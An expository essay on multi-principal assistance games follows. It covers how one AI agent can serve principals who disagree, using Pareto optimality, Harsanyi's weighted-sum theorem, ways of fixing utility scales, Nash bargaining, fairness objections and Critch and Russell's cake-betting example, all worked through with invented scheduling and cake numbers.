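# Multi-principal assistance games and Pareto-optimal policies for principals who disagree

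## One agent serving several people: the terms of the problem

Multi-principal assistance is the problem of how one AI system should act when it works for several people who disagree. The theory draws on welfare economics, voting theory and work on sequential decision-making in machine learning. It covers which courses of action leave no one needlessly worse off, how much each person's interests should count, and how the system can learn what people want when some of them would gain by misleading it.

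The problem arises whenever one output has to serve several people. A team that shares an assistant gets one meeting time, even if its members prefer different ones, and co-authors who ask an assistant to edit their document get one text back. Most assistants are derived from products for a single person. According to *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of the research, standard chat formats still have one "user" role for all human input. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how software works around this by putting everyone's messages, labeled with their names, into that one role. They find the same single-user assumption in training, which typically reduces human preferences to a single score.

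### The vocabulary, on one meeting

Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant that must schedule a one-hour project review for next week. A client may join them, but only on Wednesday. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

| Slot | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 8:00 | 10 | 0 |
| Monday 10:00 | 10 | 3 |
| Wednesday 12:00, client attends | 7 | 7 |
| Wednesday 12:00, client absent | 1 | 1 |
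| Thursday 18:00 | 5 | 5 |
| Friday 16:00 | 0 | 10 |

Ana and Ben are the *principals*, the people the agent acts for. A principal can also be a company or a state. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating agents with different owners, adds to the definition that the agent is accountable to its principal. Someone can take part in the conversation without being a principal. In the group chats of *MuPPET* (2026), a privacy test, the assistant belongs to one member of the group, and the others are just people it talks to. If Ana alone owned the assistant, it would still need to know when Ben is free, but his convenience would count only as far as she cared about it.

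The *agent* is the single system that acts for all the principals, here the assistant. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use the word for anything that follows a policy, including a robot or a corporation. One product they hoped for was office software that a whole team controls.

*Utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one principal. Critch and Russell assign it to the whole course of events, so a principal may also care how the agent reached the outcome, for example whether it took three reschedulings.

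An *observation* is something the agent learns during its task, such as the client's reply, which will come before the week begins. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does after every possible history of observations and actions. "Book Wednesday" is a policy, and so is "wait for the client's reply, then book Wednesday if she can come and Thursday if she can't". A policy may also make a choice at random.

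A *prior* is a principal's set of probabilities about the world before the agent observes anything. Ana puts the probability that the client can come at 90%, and Ben puts it at 40%. *Expected utility* is the average of the utilities a policy might bring, weighted by their probabilities. If the assistant books Wednesday whatever the client replies, Ana's expected utility is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4, and Ben's is 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. They assign the same utilities to Wednesday, so the whole gap comes from their priors.

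Critch and Russell combine these pieces in a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model of acting step by step. At each step the world is in a state that the agent cannot see directly, such as the real condition of the client's calendar. The agent receives an observation, whose probability depends on the state, and picks an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. This repeats for a fixed number of steps, and the resulting sequence of states has a utility.

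With two principals there are two such models. Ana's and Ben's models must have the same actions, possible observations and number of steps, because one agent has to act in both. They may differ in everything else, including how the world changes and how reliable the agent's sensors are. Each policy therefore has two values, Ana's expected utility under her model and Ben's under his. The set-up does not include a third, neutral model of what is true.

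### Pareto optimality, strong and weak

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, each judging by their own prior. In the easy case, everyone knows that the client will attend. Thursday evening is then not Pareto-optimal, because Wednesday gives each principal 7 instead of 5. Monday at ten, Wednesday and Friday are all Pareto-optimal.

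Ana already gets 10 from Monday at eight, the most she can get, so no change could make both her and Ben better off. Monday at eight is therefore *weakly* Pareto optimal, since weak Pareto optimality rules out only policies for which some alternative is better for everyone. It is not *strongly* Pareto optimal, the version in the definition above, because moving to ten o'clock would give Ben 3 without making Ana worse off.

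The papers are not fully consistent about which version of Pareto optimality they use. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) both describe the strong version in words but formally define the weak one. Critch and Russell's formal definition is the strong one. All three papers contain the lemma that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, for some non-negative weights. As stated, the lemma fits only the weak version, because with weight 1 on Ana and 0 on Ben, Monday at eight ties for the maximum with Monday at ten.

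When every weight is above zero, any policy that maximises the weighted sum is strongly Pareto-optimal, because any change that helped one principal without hurting another would have raised the sum. A principal whose weight is zero can miss out even on improvements that would not hurt anyone else.

Even strong Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. Friday at four satisfies it while giving Ana nothing. A NIPS reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) doubted that human principals would insist on the criterion, since people often seem to prefer a fair arrangement to an unfair one that is Pareto-optimal. An arrangement can be both fair and Pareto-optimal, as Wednesday is with 7 each, but the definition doesn't favor Wednesday over other Pareto-optimal options.

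### Before and after the facts

If the client's reply is again unknown, we can compare two policies. The compromise policy books Wednesday if she can come and Thursday if she can't. The lopsided policy books Monday at ten if she can come and Friday if she can't. The lopsided policy looks perverse because she won't be at the meeting on either day, so her reply only determines whose favourite slot is chosen.

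Ana expects 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.8 from the compromise and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0 from the lopsided policy. Ben expects 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.8 from the compromise and 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.2 from the lopsided policy. Both prefer the lopsided policy. It is also Pareto-optimal, because no other policy gives a higher combined expectation than its 16.2, so neither can gain unless the other loses.

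When the reply arrives, one of them will regret the deal. If the client can come, Ben gets 3 instead of the 7 he would have had under the compromise. If the client can't come, Ana gets 0 instead of 5.

Judging a policy *ex ante* means judging it before the agent has observed anything, or, as Desai and colleagues put it, "as evaluated before the agent has taken any actions"; judging it *ex post* means judging it after the facts are known. Ana and Ben agree only ex ante, and only because their priors differ. If they had both given the client the same chance of coming, whatever that chance was, at least one of them would have refused to swap the compromise for the lopsided policy. Critch, Critch and Russell, and Desai and colleagues all define Pareto optimality ex ante, taking each principal's expectation under that principal's own prior, and much of what is strange in their results follows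 from that choice.

### From Harsanyi to the tests of 2026

The starting point is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, whose *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) gave conditions under which a planner who respects unanimity must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. Critch (2017) dropped the assumption that everyone holds the same beliefs. He found that a Pareto-optimal policy then shifts weight toward the principal whose beliefs better predict the agent's observations, rather than keeping the weights fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Critch was a research fellow, announced the result in *New paper*, which listed open problems including how to learn people's utilities and how to make it worthwhile for people to report them honestly. Critch and Russell restated the theorem later in 2017, and Desai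 and colleagues added a small simulation in 2018. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studied a robot that must learn the preferences of several humans from their behaviour. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) followed with conditions under which people do not benefit from misleading the robot. By 2026, Yang and colleagues had tested 26 language models on three multi-user tasks, and the best model at scheduling found a valid meeting time in 80.1% of cases.

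### Three things to disagree about

When Ben writes "Not Wednesday," he may dislike meeting at noon, think the client won't come, or believe that the date is his decision and not Ana's. The formal models treat these three reasons quite differently.

A disagreement about what is good is a difference in utilities. Ana likes Monday and Ben likes Friday, and learning more about the world need not change that. All the models above can represent this kind of disagreement, and it is the only kind in Harsanyi's theorem as the later papers use it. In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), for example, principals differ in how steeply they discount future benefits. Both papers on multi-principal assistance games also deal with differences in utility, but in them each human's reward function is private. Because the robot aims at the good of the group while each human aims at their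 own, a human may have reason to exaggerate a preference through their actions. The humans in these games do not disagree about facts, since a single description of how the world works holds for all of them.

A disagreement about what is true is a difference in priors, like Ana's 90% against Ben's 40%. Evidence could in principle settle it. Critch introduced this kind of disagreement into the theory, and the papers by Critch and Russell and by Desai and colleagues kept it. Critch's paper and the one with Russell add a demanding condition: each principal must know what the other believes, know that the other knows it, and so on, and still not wish to revise their own view. Many office disagreements would not meet this condition. Ben may have heard that the client is on holiday, in which case he should tell Ana, and a theorem about differing priors isn't needed.

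In a disagreement about authority, the principals dispute whose word counts, or counts for more. Yang and colleagues come closest to modelling this. Each of their simulated users has an authority level from 1 to 10, which the assistant can see, and each user's utility has an externally set weight in the objective. In one scenario, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asks to carry on, and the assistant should follow the chief executive. But no one disputes the ranking itself. Yang and colleagues say that they test compliance with explicit rules, and that their fixed hierarchy is a test parameter, not a recommendation.

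The other models also assume the answer at the start. In Critch's model, the principals bargain over the weights before the machine exists. In their main analyses, both papers on multi-principal assistance games add up everyone's rewards, which gives each human the same weight. *MPAC* comes closer to the hard case, because no principal has authority over the others' agents and so nobody can simply decide when the agents clash. But each principal there has their own agent. If Ana and Ben share one assistant and each claims the right to set the date, none of these models can be used to decide who is right, because each needs that answer as an input.

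## Weighted sums of utilities and where the weights come from

If the principals hold the same beliefs and the agent knows what each of them wants, the usual advice is to multiply each principal's utility by a weight and maximise the total. By 1955 such sums were out of favour with economists, who doubted that anyone could measure utility or compare it between people. Abram Bergson had proposed instead that social welfare could be any function that fitted one's ethical or political values. Harsanyi derived the weighted sum from assumptions about how people and groups should choose under risk. The AI papers reach a similar formula by a geometric argument that assumes less, but neither argument determines how large the weights should be.

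### Harsanyi's premises

The theorem is about lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. "Monday at ten with probability 0.7, otherwise Friday at four" is a lottery. The probabilities are part of the lottery, so everyone uses the same ones. The theorem therefore doesn't cover disagreements about probability, such as Ana's 90% and Ben's 40% for the client's visit, and fixed weights fail when people disagree in this way.

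*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) gives a version whose first premise is that each person's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory. The most important axiom is *independence*. If Ben prefers lottery p to lottery q, he also prefers a 30% chance of p to a 30% chance of q, provided the other 70% is the same. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that someone who obeys the axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The utility numbers get their meaning from the person's preferences over lotteries. Ben's utilities were 0 for Monday at eight, 3 for Monday at ten and 10 for Friday, which means he is indifferent between Monday at ten for certain and a 30% chance of Friday with Monday at eight otherwise.

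The second premise applies the same axioms to the group. This is a strong assumption, because a committee of three that votes by majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and no utility function can represent those preferences.

The third premise is the strong form of respect for unanimity. If everyone finds p at least as good as q, so does the group, and if at least one of them strictly prefers p, the group does too.

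From these premises it follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

U_group(p) = w₁U₁(p) + w₂U₂(p) + … + wₙUₙ(p) + c

The constant c has no effect on any choice. For the weights to be unique, Karni and Weymark need a further condition, which they call Independent Prospects. For each person, there must be two lotteries that this person ranks differently while everyone else is indifferent between them. Suppose Ana and Ben have identical preferences and identical utility numbers. Weights of 1 and 1 then give the same ranking as 2 and 0, or 3 and −1. Karni and Weymark note that Harsanyi assumed the condition without stating it, and Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, call his original proof incomplete.

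### Why the sum follows

The proof for two people takes three steps. If Ana and Ben are both indifferent between p and q, the unanimity premise applies in both directions, so the group is indifferent too. The group's utility for a lottery is therefore a function F of only Ana's and Ben's expected utilities.

Now let the group toss a coin that leads to p with probability t and to q otherwise. Ana's expected utility for the whole arrangement is the average of her utilities for p and q, with t as the share of p. The same is true of Ben and, by the second premise, of the group. So if u and v are the pairs of utilities that belong to p and q, F must satisfy

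F(t·u + (1 − t)·v) = t·F(u) + (1 − t)·F(v).

Only a function whose graph is a plane respects every average in this way, so F(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c. If Ana prefers one lottery to another and Ben is indifferent, the group must share Ana's preference, so her weight is positive. The same argument shows that Ben's weight is positive.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, prove a more general result by contradiction. In the ordinary case, they start from a planner whose utility function is not a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions. A plane then separates that function from all the weighted sums, and they turn the plane's coefficients into the probabilities of a lottery. Every individual strictly prefers this lottery to an equal chance of every outcome, but the planner does not. The proof assumes that for at least one pair of outcomes,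 all the individuals prefer the same one. A designer can take from this that if an agent's utility function is not a weighted sum, there is a specific choice where the agent does not share a preference held by everyone it works for.

Real software will meet the premises only roughly. Nascimento (2026) shows in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that this does little harm. If the decision-maker rates x no more than ε below y whenever everyone finds x at least as good as y, its utility function lies within ε/2 of some weighted sum. Kurata and Nakamura study people who can't rank every pair of options, representing each person by a set of utility functions instead of one. If the planner must also respect unanimous refusals to call one option at least as good as another, it needs a set of weighted sums that covers every combination of the individuals' utility functions.

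### The supporting line

The AI papers don't require the group to have preferences. Suppose Ana and Ben must choose a plan for a joint project. Plan X gives Ana 12 and Ben 2, plan Y gives them 7 and 5, and plan Z gives them 5.5 each. If they can't agree, the project stops and both get 0.

In a diagram with Ana's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis, X is far to the right and low. Y is higher and to the left of X, Z is slightly higher and a little to the left of Y, and the no-agreement point is in the bottom-left corner.

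Critch assumes that the agent can draw a random number before it starts and use it to choose which policy to follow throughout. If it follows X with probability 0.4 and Y otherwise, Ana expects 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 7 = 9 and Ben expects 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8. This point lies on the straight line from X to Y. Mixing policies this way lets the agent reach every point in the four-sided figure whose corners are the no-agreement point, X, Y and Z. The figure is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

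Y is Pareto-optimal, so the agent can't reach any point above and to the right of it. Because the figure has no dents, we can lay a ruler through Y with the whole figure on or below it and all the points that are better for both people above it. The ruler can't slope upward, because it would then cut through the region that is better for both. If it slopes downward, there is a pair of positive weights for which all points along it have the same weighted sum of the two utilities and all points below it have a smaller one, so Y maximises that sum. The same construction works at every Pareto-optimal point, although at the ends of the frontier the ruler may be horizontal or vertical, which makes one weight zero.

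Because Y is a corner, the ruler can tilt between the slopes of the edges toward X and Z while Y remains the best choice. This happens when Ben's weight is between 5/3 and 3 times Ana's. Below that range the weighted sum is highest at X, and above it at Z.

The argument fails without random mixing. If we add a plan V that gives Ana 9 and Ben 3.5, it is Pareto-optimal among the four plans, because none of the others beats it for both people. But V's weighted sum is at least as high as X's only if Ben's weight is at least twice Ana's, and at least as high as Y's only if Ben's weight is at most 4/3 of Ana's. No weights satisfy both conditions. If the agent can mix plans, V is no longer Pareto-optimal, because the 40:60 mixture of X and Y gives Ana the same 9 and Ben 3.8.

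Critch attributes the fixed weighted sum to Harsanyi and derives it as a special case for principals who share the same beliefs. His proof, however, uses a supporting hyperplane and none of Harsanyi's premises about the group. The hyperplane gives weights for one policy in one problem, after the policy has been chosen. A group could therefore choose a Pareto-optimal policy every time and still give one principal twice the other's weight today and half of it tomorrow. Harsanyi's premises rule this out, because a group that ranks all lotteries coherently has to use the same weights for every choice. But the hyperplane argument still works when beliefs differ, since each axis can show one principal's expected utility under that principal's own prior.

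### No common unit

Now rule out lotteries, so that Ana and Ben must pick X, Y or Z outright. Three well-known rules give three different answers.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 2 | 14 | 24 | 2 |
| Y | 7 | 5 | 12 | 35 | 5 |
| Z | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 | 30.25 | 5.5 |

Maximising the sum of utilities selects X. Maximising their product, the rule in John Nash's 1950 bargaining theory, selects Y. The *maximin* rule, which maximises the utility of whoever is worst off, selects Z.

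Suppose Ben now reports his utilities on a scale with twice as many points, so that his numbers are 4, 10 and 11. His preferences haven't changed, and he would still accept and refuse the same lotteries. But the sums are now 16, 17 and 16.5, so Y wins. The maximin rule also switches to Y, where the lower number is now 7. Only the ranking by product stays the same, because doubling Ben's scale doubles the product for every plan.

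Expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer Ben's old scale to his new one, because it fixes a person's utility function only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. A weight of 2 on the old scale has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the new one, and Nascimento points out that rescaling individual utilities leaves the class of weighted sums unchanged. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until someone decides how many of Ana's units are worth one of Ben's. For this reason, Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The papers on multi-principal assistance games add up everyone's rewards, which assumes a common unit.

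The three rules need different comparisons. The sum needs comparable units but not comparable zeros. If we add 4 to every one of Ben's original utilities, each total rises by 4 and X still wins. The maximin rule compares levels, so the same change moves its choice from Z to Y. The product needs neither kind of comparison, but we must specify what happens if talks fail.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, interpret weights through the rate at which the planner would trade one person's chance of getting their best option for another's, where each person otherwise gets their worst option. With the numbers in the table, and no agreement as the worst outcome for both, one percentage point of this chance is worth 0.12 to Ana and 0.055 to Ben. A planner who adds the raw numbers will therefore give up about 2.2 points of Ben's chance to secure one point of Ana's, an explicit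 rate that Ben can object to.

Harsanyi's second argument seems to give equal weights directly. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, distinguishes it from the first as the Impartial Observer Theorem. An observer imagines being each member of society in turn, with that person's tastes and circumstances, and chooses as if there were an equal chance of being any of them. But the observer still has to compare being Ana under plan X with being Ben under plan Z, so the problem of finding a common unit remains. John Rawls also disagreed about how the observer would choose. He thought that someone who did not know which person they would be would follow the maximin rule.

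### Ways to fix the scale

The best-studied method rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1, then adds them. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived this rule from weakened versions of the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. If the worst outcome is failing to agree, X scores 1.36, Y 1.49 and Z 1.46, so Y wins.

The main axiom that Dhillon and Mertens weakened is Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example of why one might want to drop it. Two people want opposite things, and each assigns utility 1 to their own favourite and 0 to the other's. Both assign a third option the same utility, between 0 and 1. Arrow's condition forces the group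 to rank the three options in the same order whether that utility is close to 0 or close to 1, although the third option is an excellent compromise when it is close to 1. According to Dhillon and Mertens, strength of preference between two options can only show up in comparisons with other options, so a rule that reflects it must use those comparisons too.

The drawback is that options nobody chooses can change the result. If we add a plan W that gives Ana 0 and Ben 8, Ben's scale extends to 8, which shrinks his other numbers. The scores become 1.25 for X, 1.21 for Y, 1.15 for Z and 1 for W. The choice moves from Y to X, so adding Ben's favorite plan reduces what he gets from 5 to 2.

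Karni and Weymark reach the same 0-to-1 rule from Harsanyi's premises plus an axiom of impartiality, which requires the group to be indifferent between two options when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and nobody else minds. They measure strength of preference by how much switching between the options changes a person's equivalent chance of getting their best outcome. They call this a normative judgment and say it treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. If Ben would be mildly annoyed by his worst plan while Ana would lose her job over hers, the method still gives both a range of 1.

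A second method sets a zero for each person's utilities, here at no agreement, and then scales them to add up to 1 across all the options. The scores are 0.65 for X, 0.69 for Y and 0.66 for Z, so Y wins again. However, the result can depend on how the agent lists the options. If Z can take place in any of three identical rooms and the agent lists it three times, Ben's utilities for X and Y shrink more than Ana's, and X wins with 0.42 against 0.41 for Y. The 0-to-1 method doesn't have this problem, because copies of an option don't change the range.

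The third method, Nash's rule, starts from the disagreement point, which is what each person gets if there is no deal. It chooses the option with the largest product of their gains over that point. Nash proved that when lotteries are available, this is the only rule that is Pareto-optimal, treats people in symmetrical positions alike, ignores changes of scale, and keeps the same choice when rejected options are removed. In the project example with lotteries, the largest product comes from following X with probability 2/15 and Y otherwise, which gives Ana about 7.67 and Ben 4.6. A weighted sum is highest for this lottery only if Ben's weight is 5/3 of Ana's, the inverse of the ratio of their gains. Nash's rule can therefore be used to choose weights.

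These weights depend on each person's alternatives. When choosing among X, Y and Z outright, suppose Ana could get 5 on her own if talks failed. The products of the gains are then 14 for X, 10 for Y and 2.75 for Z, so X wins. If instead Ben has a fallback worth 4, he will refuse X, and Z beats Y by 8.25 to 7. The person who can more easily do without an agreement gets more. This may be realistic for two companies or states, and in Critch's setting each party's fallback is getting its own machine. In a team, it would reward the member who cares least whether the project happens.

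### The objection from fair lotteries

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, argued against the premise that the group should obey the independence axiom. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate his point with the example of two patients who need a kidney equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The planner is indifferent about who gets it, so independence implies that tossing a coin is exactly as good as giving the kidney to the first patient. Most people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance.

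Harsanyi replied in 1975 that this view leads to absurdity. After the first patient wins the coin toss, the planner again faces two people with equal needs, and so should toss again, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal answer that the first toss changed the situation, because the loser has had a fair chance and the two no longer have equal claims. Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the lottery of birth. Epstein and Segal reply that they call for a lottery only where society is indifferent between the options, and that society may no longer be indifferent once the lottery of birth has taken place.

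They also show what a group's utility function could look like if it valued fair chances. For two people with positive utilities, one family of such functions is

W = A(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are expected utilities and A is at least 0 and below 1. At A = 1 this would be the square of the sum and would rank everything as the sum does. If we set the utility of the kidney at 1 and of going without at 0, handing it over gives W = A, while the coin gives each patient 0.5 and W = 0.5A + 0.5, which is larger whenever A is below 1. At A = 0 the formula is twice the product, so with a disagreement point of zero Nash's rule also favours the coin.

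Epstein and Segal answer the objection that the group would toss coins endlessly by letting its utility function change after each draw. In one of their examples, the group tosses a coin for a unit of health and plans to split some money equally afterward. If it still maximized the product of its members' utilities after the toss, it would abandon the plan and give all the money to the loser. The function therefore has to change in the winner's favour for the group to carry out the plan.

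John Broome's reply to Diamond keeps the sum but changes how the outcomes are described. Losing a fair draw and being passed over are different outcomes for a person, so they can have different utilities. Once the utilities reflect this difference, tossing the coin can have the higher sum. Bradley and Stefánsson partly agree, but say this leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether it can be done without contradiction. They prefer a theory in which people can value chances for their own sake. Broome's approach would fit the AI models, where utility covers the whole course of events, but the designer would have to find out how much each principal minds being passed over.

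Diamond's example does not refute the ruler argument. Giving the kidney to the first patient, giving it to the second, and tossing a coin are all Pareto-optimal, and they tie under equal weights, so an agent could toss a coin whenever there is a tie. But exact ties are rare. If the first patient would gain 1 and the second 0.99, maximizing the equally weighted sum means giving the first patient the kidney, while maximizing the product still means tossing the coin.

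### Does the sum measure welfare?

Amartya Sen and, later, John Weymark objected to Harsanyi's interpretation of his own result. The numbers in the sum come from people's choices among lotteries, so they may not measure welfare. Ana's 12 for X and 7 for Y mean that she is indifferent between Y for certain and a 7/12 chance of X with no agreement otherwise. X doesn't necessarily do her 12/7 as much good as Y. Her welfare under X might be only 8, and she might accept the gamble because she likes taking risks. If every other number in the table does match welfare, total welfare is 10 under X, 12 under Y and 11 under Z. Y then gives the greatest total welfare, although the sum in Harsanyi's theorem is highest for X.

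Harsanyi thought the objection was only about words, and called Sen's way of talking a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves defends him more carefully, arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" and "happiness" did not refer to one exact numerical scale. There were several ways to turn "better for Ana" into "this much better for Ana", and ordinary usage did not determine which was correct. If so, Harsanyi was making a vague notion precise and then asking whether utilitarianism, made precise in that way, was true, rather than confusing utility with some other well-defined quantity. Greaves's answer won't convince anyone who shares Sen's confidence that he could judge gaps in welfare by introspection, without looking at lotteries.

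Karni and Weymark instead adopt, as an ethical assumption, lottery-based strength of preference as the measure that should count. That makes the theorem usable, but its moral conclusions depend on the assumption. The objection therefore matters a good deal to a developer who claims that an assistant maximises its users' total welfare. It matters much less in Critch's setting, where the principals only want a policy they can all accept, and each will judge it by their own preferences over lotteries.

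## Pareto-optimal policies when principals hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the principals assign the same probabilities to outcomes. When two principals disagree about these probabilities, the same policy is a different gamble for each. Critch and Russell use a cake-splitting example to show that an agent that keeps fixed weights on the principals' utilities can then leave both worse off than necessary, as each judges it by their own beliefs.

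### A cake of unknown colour

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. It can give the whole cake to either person or cut it in half. Each gets utility 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it, and neither cares what colour it is. Nobody has seen the cake yet. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that it is red and a 10% chance that it is green. Bob's probabilities are the reverse, and each knows what the other believes.

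An even split is worth 20 to each of them. If a policy instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 and Bob expects 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy to the split, although one of them will end up with nothing.

The policy is a bet on the colour, with cake as the stake. Critch and Russell compare it to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The birth year doesn't affect the bettors' other decisions, but whoever holds the money needs to know it to pay the winner. Similarly, the robot needs to know the colour only because Alice and Bob disagree about it.

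In Critch and Russell's version of the example, Alice and Bob disagree about the cake itself. In the version used by Critch and by Desai and colleagues, they agree about the cake but disagree about the robot's sensors, which may show the cake with a red or green tint. The numbers are the same in both versions because the calculation uses only the probabilities that Alice and Bob assign to the robot's observations.

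### No fixed weight produces the bet

Suppose instead that the robot looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities, with fixed weights r on Alice's and 1 − r on Bob's. Giving everything to Alice scores 30r, splitting scores 20, and giving everything to Bob scores 30(1 − r). None of these scores depends on the colour, so the robot has no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one.

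| Weight r on Alice | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | All to Bob or split (tie) | 0 to 20 | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Split | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | All to Alice or split (tie) | 20 to 30 | 0 to 20 |
| Above 2/3 | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

When two options tie, the robot could use the cake's colour to choose between them. At r = 1/3 it might split a red cake and give a green one to Bob. Alice would then expect 0.9 × 20 = 18 and Bob 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29. But neither of the tied options gives Alice more than half the cake, so she can't expect more than 20, which she gets if the robot always splits. The same argument holds for Bob at r = 2/3. The paper's proof attaches the r = 1/3 case to the wrong end of the scale, but this doesn't affect the result.

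So no value of r gives both of them 27. Choosing r at random before the robot starts wouldn't help either, because the two expectations add up to at most 47 for any r, however the robot breaks ties. Those from the bet add up to 54.

Merging the two priors into one does not help either. If the robot averaged them, it would assign red and green equal probability, but the scores in its weighted sum would still not depend on the colour. With equal weights, it would split the cake, and each principal would expect 20.

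### How much disagreement a bet needs

Suppose Alice's probability for red is q, Bob's is 1 − q, and the two have equal weights. The bet is now worth 30q to each of them and the split is still worth 20, so the bet is better when q is above 2/3. At 70%, the bet is worth 21 to each. At 60% it is worth only 18, so the robot should split the cake even though its owners disagree about the colour.

The threshold is above 1/2 because the first half of the cake is worth 20 and the second half adds only 10. Swapping the split for the bet risks the first half to win the second, so it raises expected utility only if 10q is more than 20(1 − q). If each half were worth 15, any q above 1/2 would be enough. If half a cake were worth 28 and a whole cake were still worth 30, q would have to exceed 14/15, so Alice and Bob's original 90% would not be enough.

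The robot's limited choice of all, half or nothing also matters. If it could cut the cake anywhere, and each extra slice were worth less than the one before, even a small disagreement would justify a small bet. In QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, a planner divides a fixed amount of goods between two people whose utility is the logarithm of what they consume. Applied to the cake with q at 60%, the planner's formula gives Alice 60% of a red cake and 40% of a green one.

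### Two outlooks, one policy

The general theorem covers many steps of observation and action. It models each principal's outlook as a POMDP, D = (S, A, T, U, O, Ω, n). Subscripts 1 and 2 mark an outlook, or any of its parts, as Alice's or Bob's respectively.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the cake case |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states of the world that the principal thinks possible | A red or green cake, then who has how much of it |
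| A | The agent's possible actions | All to Alice, half each, all to Bob |
| T | The principal's probabilities for the next state, given the present state and the action | The division always goes as the robot intends |
| U | The principal's utility for a whole sequence of states | 0, 20 or 30 |
| O | The agent's possible observations | Red, green |
| Ω | The principal's probabilities for each observation in a given state | The camera always shows the true colour |
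| n | The number of steps | One |

The list omits only the principal's probabilities for the first state. In Critch and Russell's cake example, the principals disagree about these probabilities. In the version with unreliable sensors, they disagree about Ω instead.

Two outlooks are *compatible* if they share A, O and n. A policy π gives the probability of each action after each history. The history hᵢ at step i consists of the observations o₁, …, oᵢ and the earlier actions a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁. (On observations, actions and states, the subscript is the time step.) For principal j, the probability of a whole course of events is the probability of the first state multiplied, at every step i, by

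P_j(oᵢ | sᵢ) × π(aᵢ | hᵢ) × P_j(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ).

The first factor is the probability principal j assigns to the observation in state sᵢ, and the last is the probability they assign to the next state. The middle factor has no j because both principals know the policy and so agree on how the robot will act. Averaging U_j with these probabilities gives E_j[U_j; π], the value of the policy to principal j.

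### From fixed weights to moving ones

By the supporting-line argument, the Pareto-optimal policies are those that maximise, for some non-negative weights that add up to 1,

w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π].

These fixed weights are consistent with the cake example because they apply to the value of the whole policy before the robot has seen anything, whereas r applied to the utilities after it had seen the colour. Before the colour is known, Alice's expected utility is 0.9 times her utility if the cake is red plus 0.1 times her utility if it is green. Her utility in the red case enters the sum with a factor of 0.9w₁, and Bob's with a factor of 0.1w₂. In the green case, the factors are 0.1w₁ and 0.9w₂. A robot that still weights the utilities by w₁ and w₂ alone after seeing the colour leaves out these probabilities.

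To extend this to many steps, the three papers combine the two outlooks into a single decision problem. It works as if someone tossed a weighted coin before the robot started. With probability w₁ the coin lands on 1, the world works as Alice believes, and the robot's task is to maximise Alice's utility. With probability w₂ it lands on 2, and Bob's beliefs and utility apply instead. The papers call the result B, and it stays the same throughout. The robot never sees B, but its observations may give it clues.

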